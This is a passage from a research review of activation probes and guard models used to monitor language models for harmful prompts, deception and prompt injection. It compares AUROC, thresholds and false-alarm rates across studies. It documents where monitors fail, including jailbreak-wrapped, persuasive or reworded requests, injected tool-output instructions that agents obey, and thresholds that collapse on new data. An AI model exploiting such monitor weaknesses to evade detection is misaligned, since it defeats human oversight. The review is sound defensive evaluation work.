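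Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), by measuring how much of a feature's weight survives the loss of any one dataset:

rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of feature j without Dᵢ) / (weight of feature j with all the data).

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one of the datasets is left out has an r of 0.05. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had an r below 0.5. Removing these 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

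A larger collection gave similar results. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five types of probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation, but the AUROCs of the five types ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 on held-out datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear probe's hit rate was 97.4% in cross-validation but averaged 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets with both classes, even with a new threshold for each dataset. Both studies come from the same company and share an author, so this isn't an independent replication.

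### Related datasets in the training data

A held-out dataset can still closely resemble datasets in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both lists of harmful requests. The probe detected about 71% of the requests in these two when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but about 45% when Fomin held out both together.

Training on only one harmful dataset gives worse results. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. The table compares their hit rates on unfamiliar harmful datasets with Fomin's, for probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

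| Study | Harmful data in training | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Fomin | All the other harmful and mixed datasets | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The two studies also used different classifiers and harmless data, so the variety of the harmful data may not explain the whole difference. Part of the collapse could come from where the threshold was set. A probe can rank unfamiliar harmful requests above harmless ones and still score most of the harmful ones below the threshold, and hit rates alone can't rule this out.

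Wang and colleagues could not use accuracy on familiar data to choose a layer, because the middle and last layers both had accuracies of 99.5% to 99.7% on Llama and Gemma-3-4B. On AdvBench, the last layer did better on Llama (41.7% versus 31.7%), while the middle layer did better on Gemma (38.4% versus 34.2%).

### Rankings on held-out benchmarks

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared two ways of building a probe that reads every layer. The class-mean method uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as the direction for each layer. The trained linear method fits a logistic regression at each layer. Both then combine the layers' scores with another logistic regression. The table gives AUROC, averaged over nine models.

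| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | Class means, all layers | Trained linear, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.941 | 0.911 | 0.954 |
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 |
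| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

On the random split, the class-mean method comes last, behind even a single-layer probe. On held-out benchmarks, it beats the single-layer probe by 0.047 on average and ties with the trained linear method. But the tie depends on the choice of benchmarks. Without ToxicChat, the trained method would lead by 0.014, and without DoNotAnswer, the class-mean method would lead by 0.010.

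Sim and Park also measured how far apart the two classes are along each layer's direction, relative to the spread within each class. On the three benchmarks they had labeled hard, the trained method's separation fell from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the held-out benchmark, while the class-mean method's fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Logistic regression can give a large weight to any activation that helps on the training mixture, including activations that help only on particular datasets. Averaging is less likely to do this.

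Fomin tested a related method, which compares a prompt's activations with the average of each class and accounts for their spread. Its held-out accuracy was 76.0%, against 81.8% for logistic regression. This gap comes entirely from two datasets of prompt injections, BIPIA and LLMail. On the remaining prompts, the class-average method was about 3 points more accurate than logistic regression. It may do badly on injections because the attack is a small part of an otherwise ordinary text.

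In the same data, neither SAE features nor raw activations are consistently better. On Llama, raw activations have a higher pooled AUROC on held-out datasets (0.912 vs. 0.838) and higher average accuracy (81.8% vs. 74.5%). But the SAE probe is more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets, and BIPIA, the largest dataset, accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.3-point gap in average accuracy. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe has higher average accuracy (76.2% vs. 68.3%).

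### What a word baseline can establish

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier on single words and short word sequences as a text-only baseline. On new prompts from the training datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This shows that words are enough to separate those datasets, but the probes could have reached similar scores by other means.

Researchers tested the probes on prompts in which GPT-4o had replaced the harmful words with harmless ones but kept the structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to associate a certain way of phrasing requests with harm. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarmingly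 worded prompts in XSTest.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn surface patterns. Their results support this for probes trained on two datasets, but such training data include few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so training does little to teach a probe to tell the two apart. The models did contain the information needed to do so, since the three tested classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in each of four datasets when asked directly whether the prompts were safe.

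### Words and activations on held-out data

A text-only baseline can also use shortcuts, so it needs a held-out-source test too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports one for detectors that check whether a text complies with a written rule, such as a data-protection law. The probe is a single class-mean direction from about ten pairs of texts per dataset, applied to a small Llama model. The researchers held out each of 11 datasets in turn and compared the probe with weighted word counts. The table gives AUROC.

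| Held-out dataset | Subject | Probe | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | Regulation | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| TRIDENT-finance | Professional questions | 0.737 | 0.836 |
| TRIDENT-law | Professional questions | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| TRIDENT-med | Professional questions | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| ToxicChat | Safety | 0.706 | 0.674 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Safety | 0.708 | 0.725 |
| Aegis 1.0 | Safety | 0.639 | 0.685 |
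| Aegis 2.0 | Safety | 0.694 | 0.661 |
| WildGuard | Safety | 0.718 | 0.623 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| BeaverTails | Safety | 0.820 | 0.703 |
| Mean | | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The probe and the word-only classifier have equal mean scores, but their scores differ widely on several datasets. The word-only classifier does better on six of the 11, including all three TRIDENT datasets. When one TRIDENT dataset is held out, the other two remain in the training data, which probably helps the word-only classifier. Without these three datasets, the probe's mean would be 0.726 and the word-only classifier's 0.671. Sadhu and colleagues report that their probe did not meet the criterion they had set in advance for beating simple baselines.

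They also withheld whole families of data, training the probe either without compliance datasets or without safety datasets. Its AUROC on the missing family was near chance (0.55 in one case and 0.48 in the other). The probe had transferred between related datasets, but it did not transfer from one kind of violation to another.

### Test data that words can't solve

Sadhu and colleagues concluded that four of seven public compliance benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a detector applies a rule, because a word-count classifier that ignores the rule can solve them. On DynaBench, for example, this classifier has an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.784 for the probe.

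They then deleted the rule from each test case, shuffled it or replaced it with another. None of these changes affected the accuracy of any guard model or probe they tested. This is unsurprising for the guard models that never receive the rule, such as Llama Guard 3. Latent Policy Guard does receive it and correctly located the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but its verdict barely changed when the team replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct.

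To test this directly, the team built a benchmark that combines two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label alone. Here is an invented example:

| | Company deletes data after 60 days | Company deletes data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep data for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

If all four combinations are equally common, a classifier that adds up a weight for every word has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Its score is the total weight of the words in the rule plus the total for the scenario. If the 400-day scenario has the higher total, that helps the classifier under the 90-day rule and hurts it just as much under the one-year rule. The rules' totals cancel out in the same way. None of the fast detectors passed this test, but step-by-step reasoning did.

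Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, wanted to predict a probe's performance from the size of the model and the number of labels. They needed harder data because the words alone reveal the label in many public datasets. On some of these, a probe nearly reaches its best possible score after 32 labelled examples, which leaves little improvement to measure.

Wu and Wei built six datasets of up to a million examples each from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One dataset pairs a true statement that a man served in the United States Army with a false one that names the Marine Corps. Another pairs a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes with one about stage money. Claude wrote the pairs of requests, and Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side of the pairs so that later pairs could use them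 on the other.

They define a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC. For the true-or-false task, they tested the kind of probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had used on Claude, which reads every layer, on seven Qwen2.5 models. With N billion parameters and D labels, the error approximately follows

E(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22).

F is the error that remains however many labels the researcher adds, and each doubling of model size lowers it by about 14%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.51 with 32 labels, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.90 with a million. Its predictions differ from the measured errors by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at most. With different constants, the formula fits four other model families about as well.

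A linear probe on the last token approaches its best score with fewer labels than the all-layer probe, but the all-layer probe overtakes it when labels are plentiful. Two teams could therefore rank the same two probes differently if one has 500 labels and the other has 500,000. On a public dataset where both probes score close to the maximum after 32 labels, neither team would see much difference between them.

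### Where probes clearly beat the words

In Sadhu and colleagues' audit, the probe's largest lead over a word baseline is on OmniCompliance, where the probe scores 0.783 and the baseline 0.523 when trained on other datasets. A word baseline trained on OmniCompliance itself scores 0.896, so the words there do predict the label, although the team attributes the probe's lead to having removed the field that gave the label away by stating each case's outcome. The probe leads because its direction transfers to differently worded cases better than word patterns do, at least when the training data include related subjects such as law and finance.

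A probe can also outperform a classifier that sees only words because the words contain almost no information about the label. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. For every size, the best probe at the end of the reply had an AUROC of at least 0.998, which was 0.442 to 0.522 higher than a word-count baseline.

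Kumar takes the growth of this lead as evidence that larger models represent deception in ways less visible in the text. However, the baseline's AUROC was below 0.5 for the two largest models, which inflates the lead. If we set those two scores to 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, the lead is between 0.44 and 0.50 for all four sizes.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive replies were correct answers, because the model had failed to lie. Kumar tested these replies separately on two of the models, and the probe detected them as well as the real lies. The probe may therefore be responding to the instruction to deceive, which is hard to infer from the words of a short factual answer.

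These probes also transferred badly to other kinds of deception. For the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on replies that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Across all sizes and pairs of datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. A probe that far outperforms a words-only classifier on one dataset may therefore still fail on another.

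More varied training data helped the probe handle changes of style. When models answered in styles such as pirate speech or sarcasm, the largest model's probe fell to chance. After Kumar added examples in four of the eight styles to the training data, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four.

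## Decision thresholds and false-alarm rates

Most of the results on held-out data are AUROCs, but a monitor runs at a single threshold, usually a strict one. Detectors can rank differently at that threshold than they do by AUROC, and a threshold set on one dataset may fail on another.

### Crossing curves

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. AUROC is the area under the curve of hit rate plotted against false-alarm rate. If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, it has the higher AUROC and catches more at every false-alarm rate. If the curves cross, which detector is better depends on the false-alarm rate.

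Suppose the scores that two detectors give to harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful texts, detector A's scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and detector B's have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2. If we write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation on harmful texts, a threshold t gives

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t) and hit rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ) / σ),

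where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.868 |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 53% |
| Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 64% | 67% |
| Hit rate at 10% false alarms | 76% | 73% |
| Hit rate at 20% false alarms | 88% | 80% |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. B gives many harmful texts very high scores, but it scores 11% of all harmful texts below the average harmless text, compared with 2% for A. Those low scores reduce B's AUROC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the threshold is 2.33, and a harmful text that scores below it is a miss no matter how low its score.

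If harmful and harmless scores have the same spread, the curves can't cross, and the AUROC determines the hit rate at every false-alarm rate. Tsatsos used this assumption to convert AUROCs into distances between the two classes. Under it, B's hit rate at 1% false alarms would be 23%, less than half the true value.

The ranking of real detectors can also depend on whether they are compared by AUROC or by the share of harmful requests they flag at a fixed false-alarm rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts and tested it on 647 harmful requests in several wordings. On indirectly worded requests, the guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 and flagged 54%, while another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an AUROC of 0.86 but flagged 59%. On plainly worded requests, WildGuard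 scored higher on both measures.

Retraining a probe can also improve one measure while worsening the other. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retrained a probe that predicts refusals to focus on false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its hit rate at a threshold set for 10% false alarms rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. A version aimed at 5% did worse than the original at that target, with a hit rate of 57.4% instead of 71.9%. Gao had seen the test results before running this experiment, so it illustrates that the two measures can diverge but doesn't establish that the new training method is better.

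### F1 and the share of harmful texts

F1, unlike the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, depends on the share of harmful texts in the test set. If that share is s, a detector with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f has

F1 = 2sh / (s(1 + h) + (1 − s)f).

Suppose one company runs detector A at 10% false alarms and another runs detector B at 1%.

| Share of harmful texts | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
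| 50% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Detector A has the higher F1 on a balanced test set, and detector B has the higher F1 on the other two. Among 10,000 texts of which 100 are harmful, A catches 76 and raises 990 false alarms, while B catches 53 and raises 99. Many safety benchmarks are at least a third harmful, and the proportion in ordinary traffic is presumably far lower, so F1 on a benchmark can favour a detector that would raise more false alarms than its operator could handle.

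### Average precision and a fixed threshold

A comparison of guard models shows the effect of a fixed threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which measures how well a language model reconstructs hidden words in a text, first when told the text is safe and then when told it is unsafe. LLaDA-Guard then assigns the label that gave the better reconstruction.

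The table gives each model's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and its average precision, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and average precision combines its values over all thresholds.

| Guard model | ToxicChat, average precision | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, average precision | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | Mean of six datasets, average precision | Mean of six datasets, F1 |
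|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.8 | 68.9 | 86.2 | 68.5 | 94.1 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 83.8 | 70.6 | 85.2 | 72.6 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.5 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 92.7 | 84.9 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest mean average precision, but its F1 is 8.7 points lower than LLaDA-Guard's on ToxicChat and 6.7 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. These two datasets account for all of LLaDA-Guard's lead in mean F1. On the other four, Qwen3Guard's F1 is higher by an average of 0.6 points.

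Lek and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 because tuning it requires knowing what share of the texts are harmful, and operators often don't know this for their own traffic. That is reasonable, and the results are useful to someone who will run these models without tuning. But 0.5 suits some models much better than others. On the SafeRLHF dataset, ShieldGemma-2B has an average precision of 90.9 but an F1 of 26.2, so it ranks the texts well but scores most of the harmful ones below the threshold. Qwen3Guard might well overtake LLaDA-Guard on ToxicChat if the threshold were tuned for that dataset, since its average precision there is more than 5 points higher.

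### Thresholds that fail on new data

Tsatsos tested how thresholds transfer to other data by applying probes trained on XSTest to 2,474 prompts from other sources. Most came from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark containing toxic requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. The rest were ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the probe flagged. The default threshold is an estimated probability of 0.5, and the XSTest threshold is set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

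| Model | Toxic, default threshold | Harmless but alarming, default threshold | Ordinary, default threshold | Toxic, XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67 | 29 | 3 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 35 | 1 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 42 | 3 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 | 29 | 0 | 34 |

At the default threshold, a monitor built on these probes would block between 29% and 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, but almost no ordinary ones. The AUROC also depends on which harmless prompts are used. It is between 0.67 and 0.84 for separating toxic requests from harmless ones that sound harmful, and at least 0.94 for separating them from ordinary instructions.

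The XSTest threshold was meant to catch 90%, but it catches only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests. The change of dataset may not be the only cause. The threshold must be higher than the default, because it flags far fewer toxic requests. On XSTest prompts that the probe hasn't seen, a threshold that catches 90% would probably be lower than the default, given AUROCs of about 0.9. Tsatsos therefore probably set the threshold on the probe's training prompts, which tend to get more extreme scores than new prompts. If so, it would also miss many new XSTest prompts.

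Gao tested whether monitors could predict when an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. Thresholds set on separate calibration data to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% on the test cases for the main probe and 20.0% for a detector that combined the probe with the visible text. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

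Another probe in the same test, which averages activations over the whole request, had the opposite problem. Its AUROC on single attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it raised no alarms, so it missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether a paper counts attempts or cases. If a case contains ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in that case is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two papers could therefore both report a 5% false-alarm rate for very different monitors if one counts attempts and the other counts cases.

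Strict thresholds also need a lot of harmless data. Suppose a researcher uses the highest of m harmless calibration scores as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds a target α only if none of the m scores came from the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the researcher needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets its false-alarm target takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. Gao had only 23 for one browser-agent benchmark, too few even for a 10% target, and therefore reported no threshold for it.

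### Comparison with the model's own refusals

A language model that refuses a request has in effect flagged it, so its refusals have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate like any detector's. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) measured 38 activation probes on 15 open chat models against the models' own refusals. They set each probe's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged with the share the model refused.

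They were mainly interested in Latent Guard, a probe that Zhao and others proposed in 2025. Zhao's team had reported that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and the decision to refuse at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. Latent Guard reads the instruction token, so that it can notice harm even when the model is about to comply. Its score is the average over all layers of

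cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻),

where h is the list of activations at a layer, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for harmful and harmless training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists.

The test set contains 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones use slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. Of the 536 harmless ones, 300 have the same kind of jailbreak wrapper and 236 are ordinary instructions with alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

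Suppose a model refuses a share r of the harmful prompts, and a probe flags a share h_ref of those and a share h_ans of the ones the model answers. The probe's gain over the refusals is

gain = r·h_ref + (1 − r)·h_ans − r = (1 − r)·h_ans − r·(1 − h_ref).

The first term of the last expression is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers and the probe catches, and the second is the share that the model refuses and the probe misses. For Gemma-3-12B, Latent Guard's score at the template token flags 95% of the refused prompts and 24% of the answered ones. With a refusal rate of r = 0.325, the terms are 0.162 and 0.016, so the probe flags about 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refuses. Llama-3-8B refuses 63.7% of the harmful prompts, and the same score flags 88% of those and 12% of the answered ones. The terms are 0.044 and 0.076, so the probe flags about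 3 points fewer than the model refuses.

### Latent Guard against word counts

Mishra and colleagues trained text-only baselines on the same examples as the probes. One used weighted word counts, and two used sentence embeddings, in which a separate small model summarises a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The table gives medians over the 15 models for 2,000 training examples per class, with all the probes reading the instruction token. Llama Guard 3 had no additional training.

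| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at the refusals' false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard, standardised activations, later layers | 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.81 | 34.9% |
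| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | | 32.1% |

Word counts have a higher AUROC than the published version of Latent Guard on every model. That version uses 100 training examples per class and has a median AUROC of 0.62, which rises only to 0.65 with more training data. At the same false-alarm rate as the refusals, Latent Guard and the word counts catch almost the same share of harmful cases when both have 2,000 examples per class. The version of Latent Guard with standardised activations catches 6 percentage points more than the word counts, despite its lower AUROC. Latent Guard is therefore worse than counting words by AUROC, but not at the low false-alarm rates at which a monitor would run.

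Neither version of Latent Guard catches as many harmful requests as the refusals do. The linear probe does about as well as the embedding classifiers overall. Its one clear advantage is on harmful requests framed as persuasive arguments, where its AUROC is 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings.

### The gain at the template token

Moving the published Latent Guard from the instruction token to the template token raises the median share it catches from 22.5% to 43.9%, compared with a median of 32.1% for the refusals. These medians are calculated separately, and the median gain within a model is smaller, at 7.4 points. The gain is clearly positive in 12 of the 15 models.

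Part of this gain comes from how the team identified refusals. It searched each reply for phrases from a fixed list, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. Another language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, and classed only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals without a listed phrase. With better labels, more harmful prompts would count as refused and the probe's gain would shrink.

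How much it would shrink is uncertain, because the check didn't focus on the replies whose prompts the probe had flagged. The team read the openings of twelve of those. Two were refusals, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright. The search also makes the opposite mistake of classing other replies as refusals. Of the 39 replies to persuasive requests that it classed as refusals, only 17 were.

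Mishra and colleagues also argue that the template-token score measures the model's decision to refuse, not an independent judgement of harm. They tested this on prompts that one model refused and another answered, using a statistic that is 0 if the models' scores depend only on the prompt and 1 if each model's scores match its own refusals perfectly. The statistic for Latent Guard is 0.05 at the instruction token and 0.42 at the template token. All the probes above 0.25 catch 4 to 10 points more than the refusals do, and those below 0.19 catch at most about 3 points more.

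This may partly explain why Llorente-Saguer's last-token probes, discussed earlier, caught far more harmful prompts when the chat template surrounded those prompts. A probe that tracks the decision to refuse can still be useful, because it also responds when the model nearly refuses but gives a hedged answer. It can't be expected to catch a harmful request that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

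### Changing only the readout or only the direction

Latent Guard differs from a linear probe in two ways. It averages cosines over all layers instead of projecting the activations of one layer, and it computes its direction from class averages instead of training it. Mishra and colleagues changed these one at a time at the instruction token, using 2,000 examples per class. Reading the class-average direction at one layer raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.741, and replacing it with a trained direction raised the AUROC further to 0.806. Switching to one layer therefore accounts for somewhat more of the difference than training the direction, at least when the switch is made first.

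With 100 examples per class, every penalty strength had a cross-validated AUROC of about 1, so the researchers needed a rule for breaking ties. The linear probe selected by their rule caught 40.3% of harmful prompts at the template token. Using the strongest penalty instead raised this to 47.9%, the highest rate among the 38 probes. The 7.6-point difference is as large as Latent Guard's median gain over the refusals.

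### The choice of harmless prompts

Matching false-alarm rates prevents a detector from scoring higher just by flagging more texts, but the result depends on which harmless texts are used to set the threshold. The table gives the median gain over the refusals, in percentage points, when the threshold and the refusals' false-alarm rate are calculated from all the harmless prompts or from only one kind.

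| Detector | All harmless prompts | Jailbreak wrappers only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, instruction token | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
| Latent Guard, template token | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Linear probe, instruction token, 2,000 examples per class | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Small neural network on embeddings | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

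The linear probe does 47 points better than the refusals when its threshold is set on harmless prompts with alarming words, but 8 points worse when the threshold is set on harmless prompts with jailbreak wrappers. Its training data included many harmless requests that sound harmful, so it learned to give such requests low scores. At the threshold set on alarming words, it also flags 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wrappers, while the typical model refuses only 4% of them.

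With a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flags 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the models answered, which agrees with Zhao's report that the harm signal survives jailbreaks. But the probe also flags 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. The two teams therefore reached different conclusions about jailbreaks partly because they used different harmless prompts.

Matching false-alarm rates also avoids the problem of thresholds that fail on new data, because the researchers set each threshold on the test prompts, which an operator can't do. Llama Guard 3, for example, ranks persuasive requests almost as well as plain ones, but at its own threshold it flags only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it catches. The match is also imprecise, because the typical threshold is based on about 24 flagged harmless prompts.

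The gain formula assumes that a probe replaces the model's refusals, although a company would run both. Missing a request that the model refuses anyway does no harm, so h_ans may be the more relevant number. Karne recommends measuring hit rates on answered requests for this reason, and found that every detector tested had a lower hit rate on them than on refused requests. In Mishra and colleagues' study, h_ans is 18% for Latent Guard at the template token, 19% for Llama Guard 3, and 52% for Jev, a commercial model that reads only the prompt and a written definition of harm. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed its training data, which could include these benchmarks.

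## Published comparisons of probes with language-model classifiers

Researchers have claimed since at least 2024 that probes, which need little compute, can perform as well as language-model classifiers. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports that simple probes are competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false-alarm rate and generalisation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) recommends probes as an alternative to external guard models, based on F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks with one 8-billion-parameter model. If probes do perform as well, a company can monitor all its traffic at almost no cost. Three studies have compared the two kinds of detector in more detail, with very different amounts of training data and tuning for the probes and the classifiers.

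### Anthropic's probes and smaller Claude models

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on a large Claude model to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons, and compared them with smaller Claude models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers for the same task. Every trained classifier learned from the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 attacks that human testers had used to get harmful answers from other Claude models.

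Running the smaller models takes about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the full-size one. The two best probes ranked between the 2% and 9% models, which is the basis for the claim that a probe matches a classifier 2% of the main model's size.

That result depends on the pooling rule. One of the two best probes smooths its token scores with an exponential moving average and takes the highest value. The team trained it the same way as a plain mean probe, so the two differ only in how they combine token scores on a new prompt. The mean probe did worse than even the 0.6% model, so changing the pooling rule after training made more difference than replacing a 0.6% model with a 2% one.

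The other successful probe uses prompted probing, with an appended question about biological harm. It takes about 3% as much compute as the main model, more than the 2% model it only modestly outperforms, so it saves little or no compute.

The probes may also have been tuned more than the smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues chose the probes' penalty strength from powers of ten in an earlier experiment on similar data, and picked the smoothing constant that did best in preliminary tests. They report no search for the smaller models. They also note that these models were pretrained on an amount of text proportional to their size, and that using more text, or training them to imitate a larger model, might give them the advantage. With these changes, a probe might match only a model smaller than 2%.

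### One retrained layer

Cunningham and colleagues also retrained only the final layer of the full-size model. In their summary, they claim that classifiers of this kind outperform a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, but in the results section they describe the two as performing at a similar level. The scores are averages over only three orderings of the training data, so a small lead could be noise. Even if the two perform equally well, the retrained layer has the advantage of using about 4% of the main model's compute instead of 25%. These percentages are illustrative because the real ones are confidential.

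Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The team set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of retrained layers, after early experiments showed that this rule gave rates close to those with the best test performance. If those experiments used the same test data as the final comparison, this choice introduced some selection bias.

The retrained-layer classifiers had much higher loss than the fully trained models on new examples from the training distribution. Their loss was about as high as that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test data. A researcher who chose a classifier by this loss would have chosen a fully trained model over the retrained layer, even though it did no better on the test data.

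None of the attackers had targeted these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, and fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on the same examples. They also prompted six language models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B, to act as classifiers. They took test data from six other sources, labeled it with GPT-4o and removed the ambiguous cases.

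The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, which the paper describes as comparable to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The closeness of the match is unclear because the paper gives two different averages for the same prompted models, both said to cover the six test sets. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B has 0.877 in one place and 0.916 in another, while prompted Llama-3.3-70B has 0.929 and 0.970. The probe therefore either outperforms the prompted 8B model by 0.04 or ties with it.

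At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B also caught more than the probes at this rate, so the match in AUROC doesn't mean that detection rates match at a strict threshold.

McKenzie and colleagues tuned both the probes and the prompted models, which is unusual in this literature. For the probes, they searched a grid of hyperparameters, chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, and compared six pooling rules. They tried four prompts for each prompted model. They chose the pooling rule and the prompts using development data from four of the six test sources.

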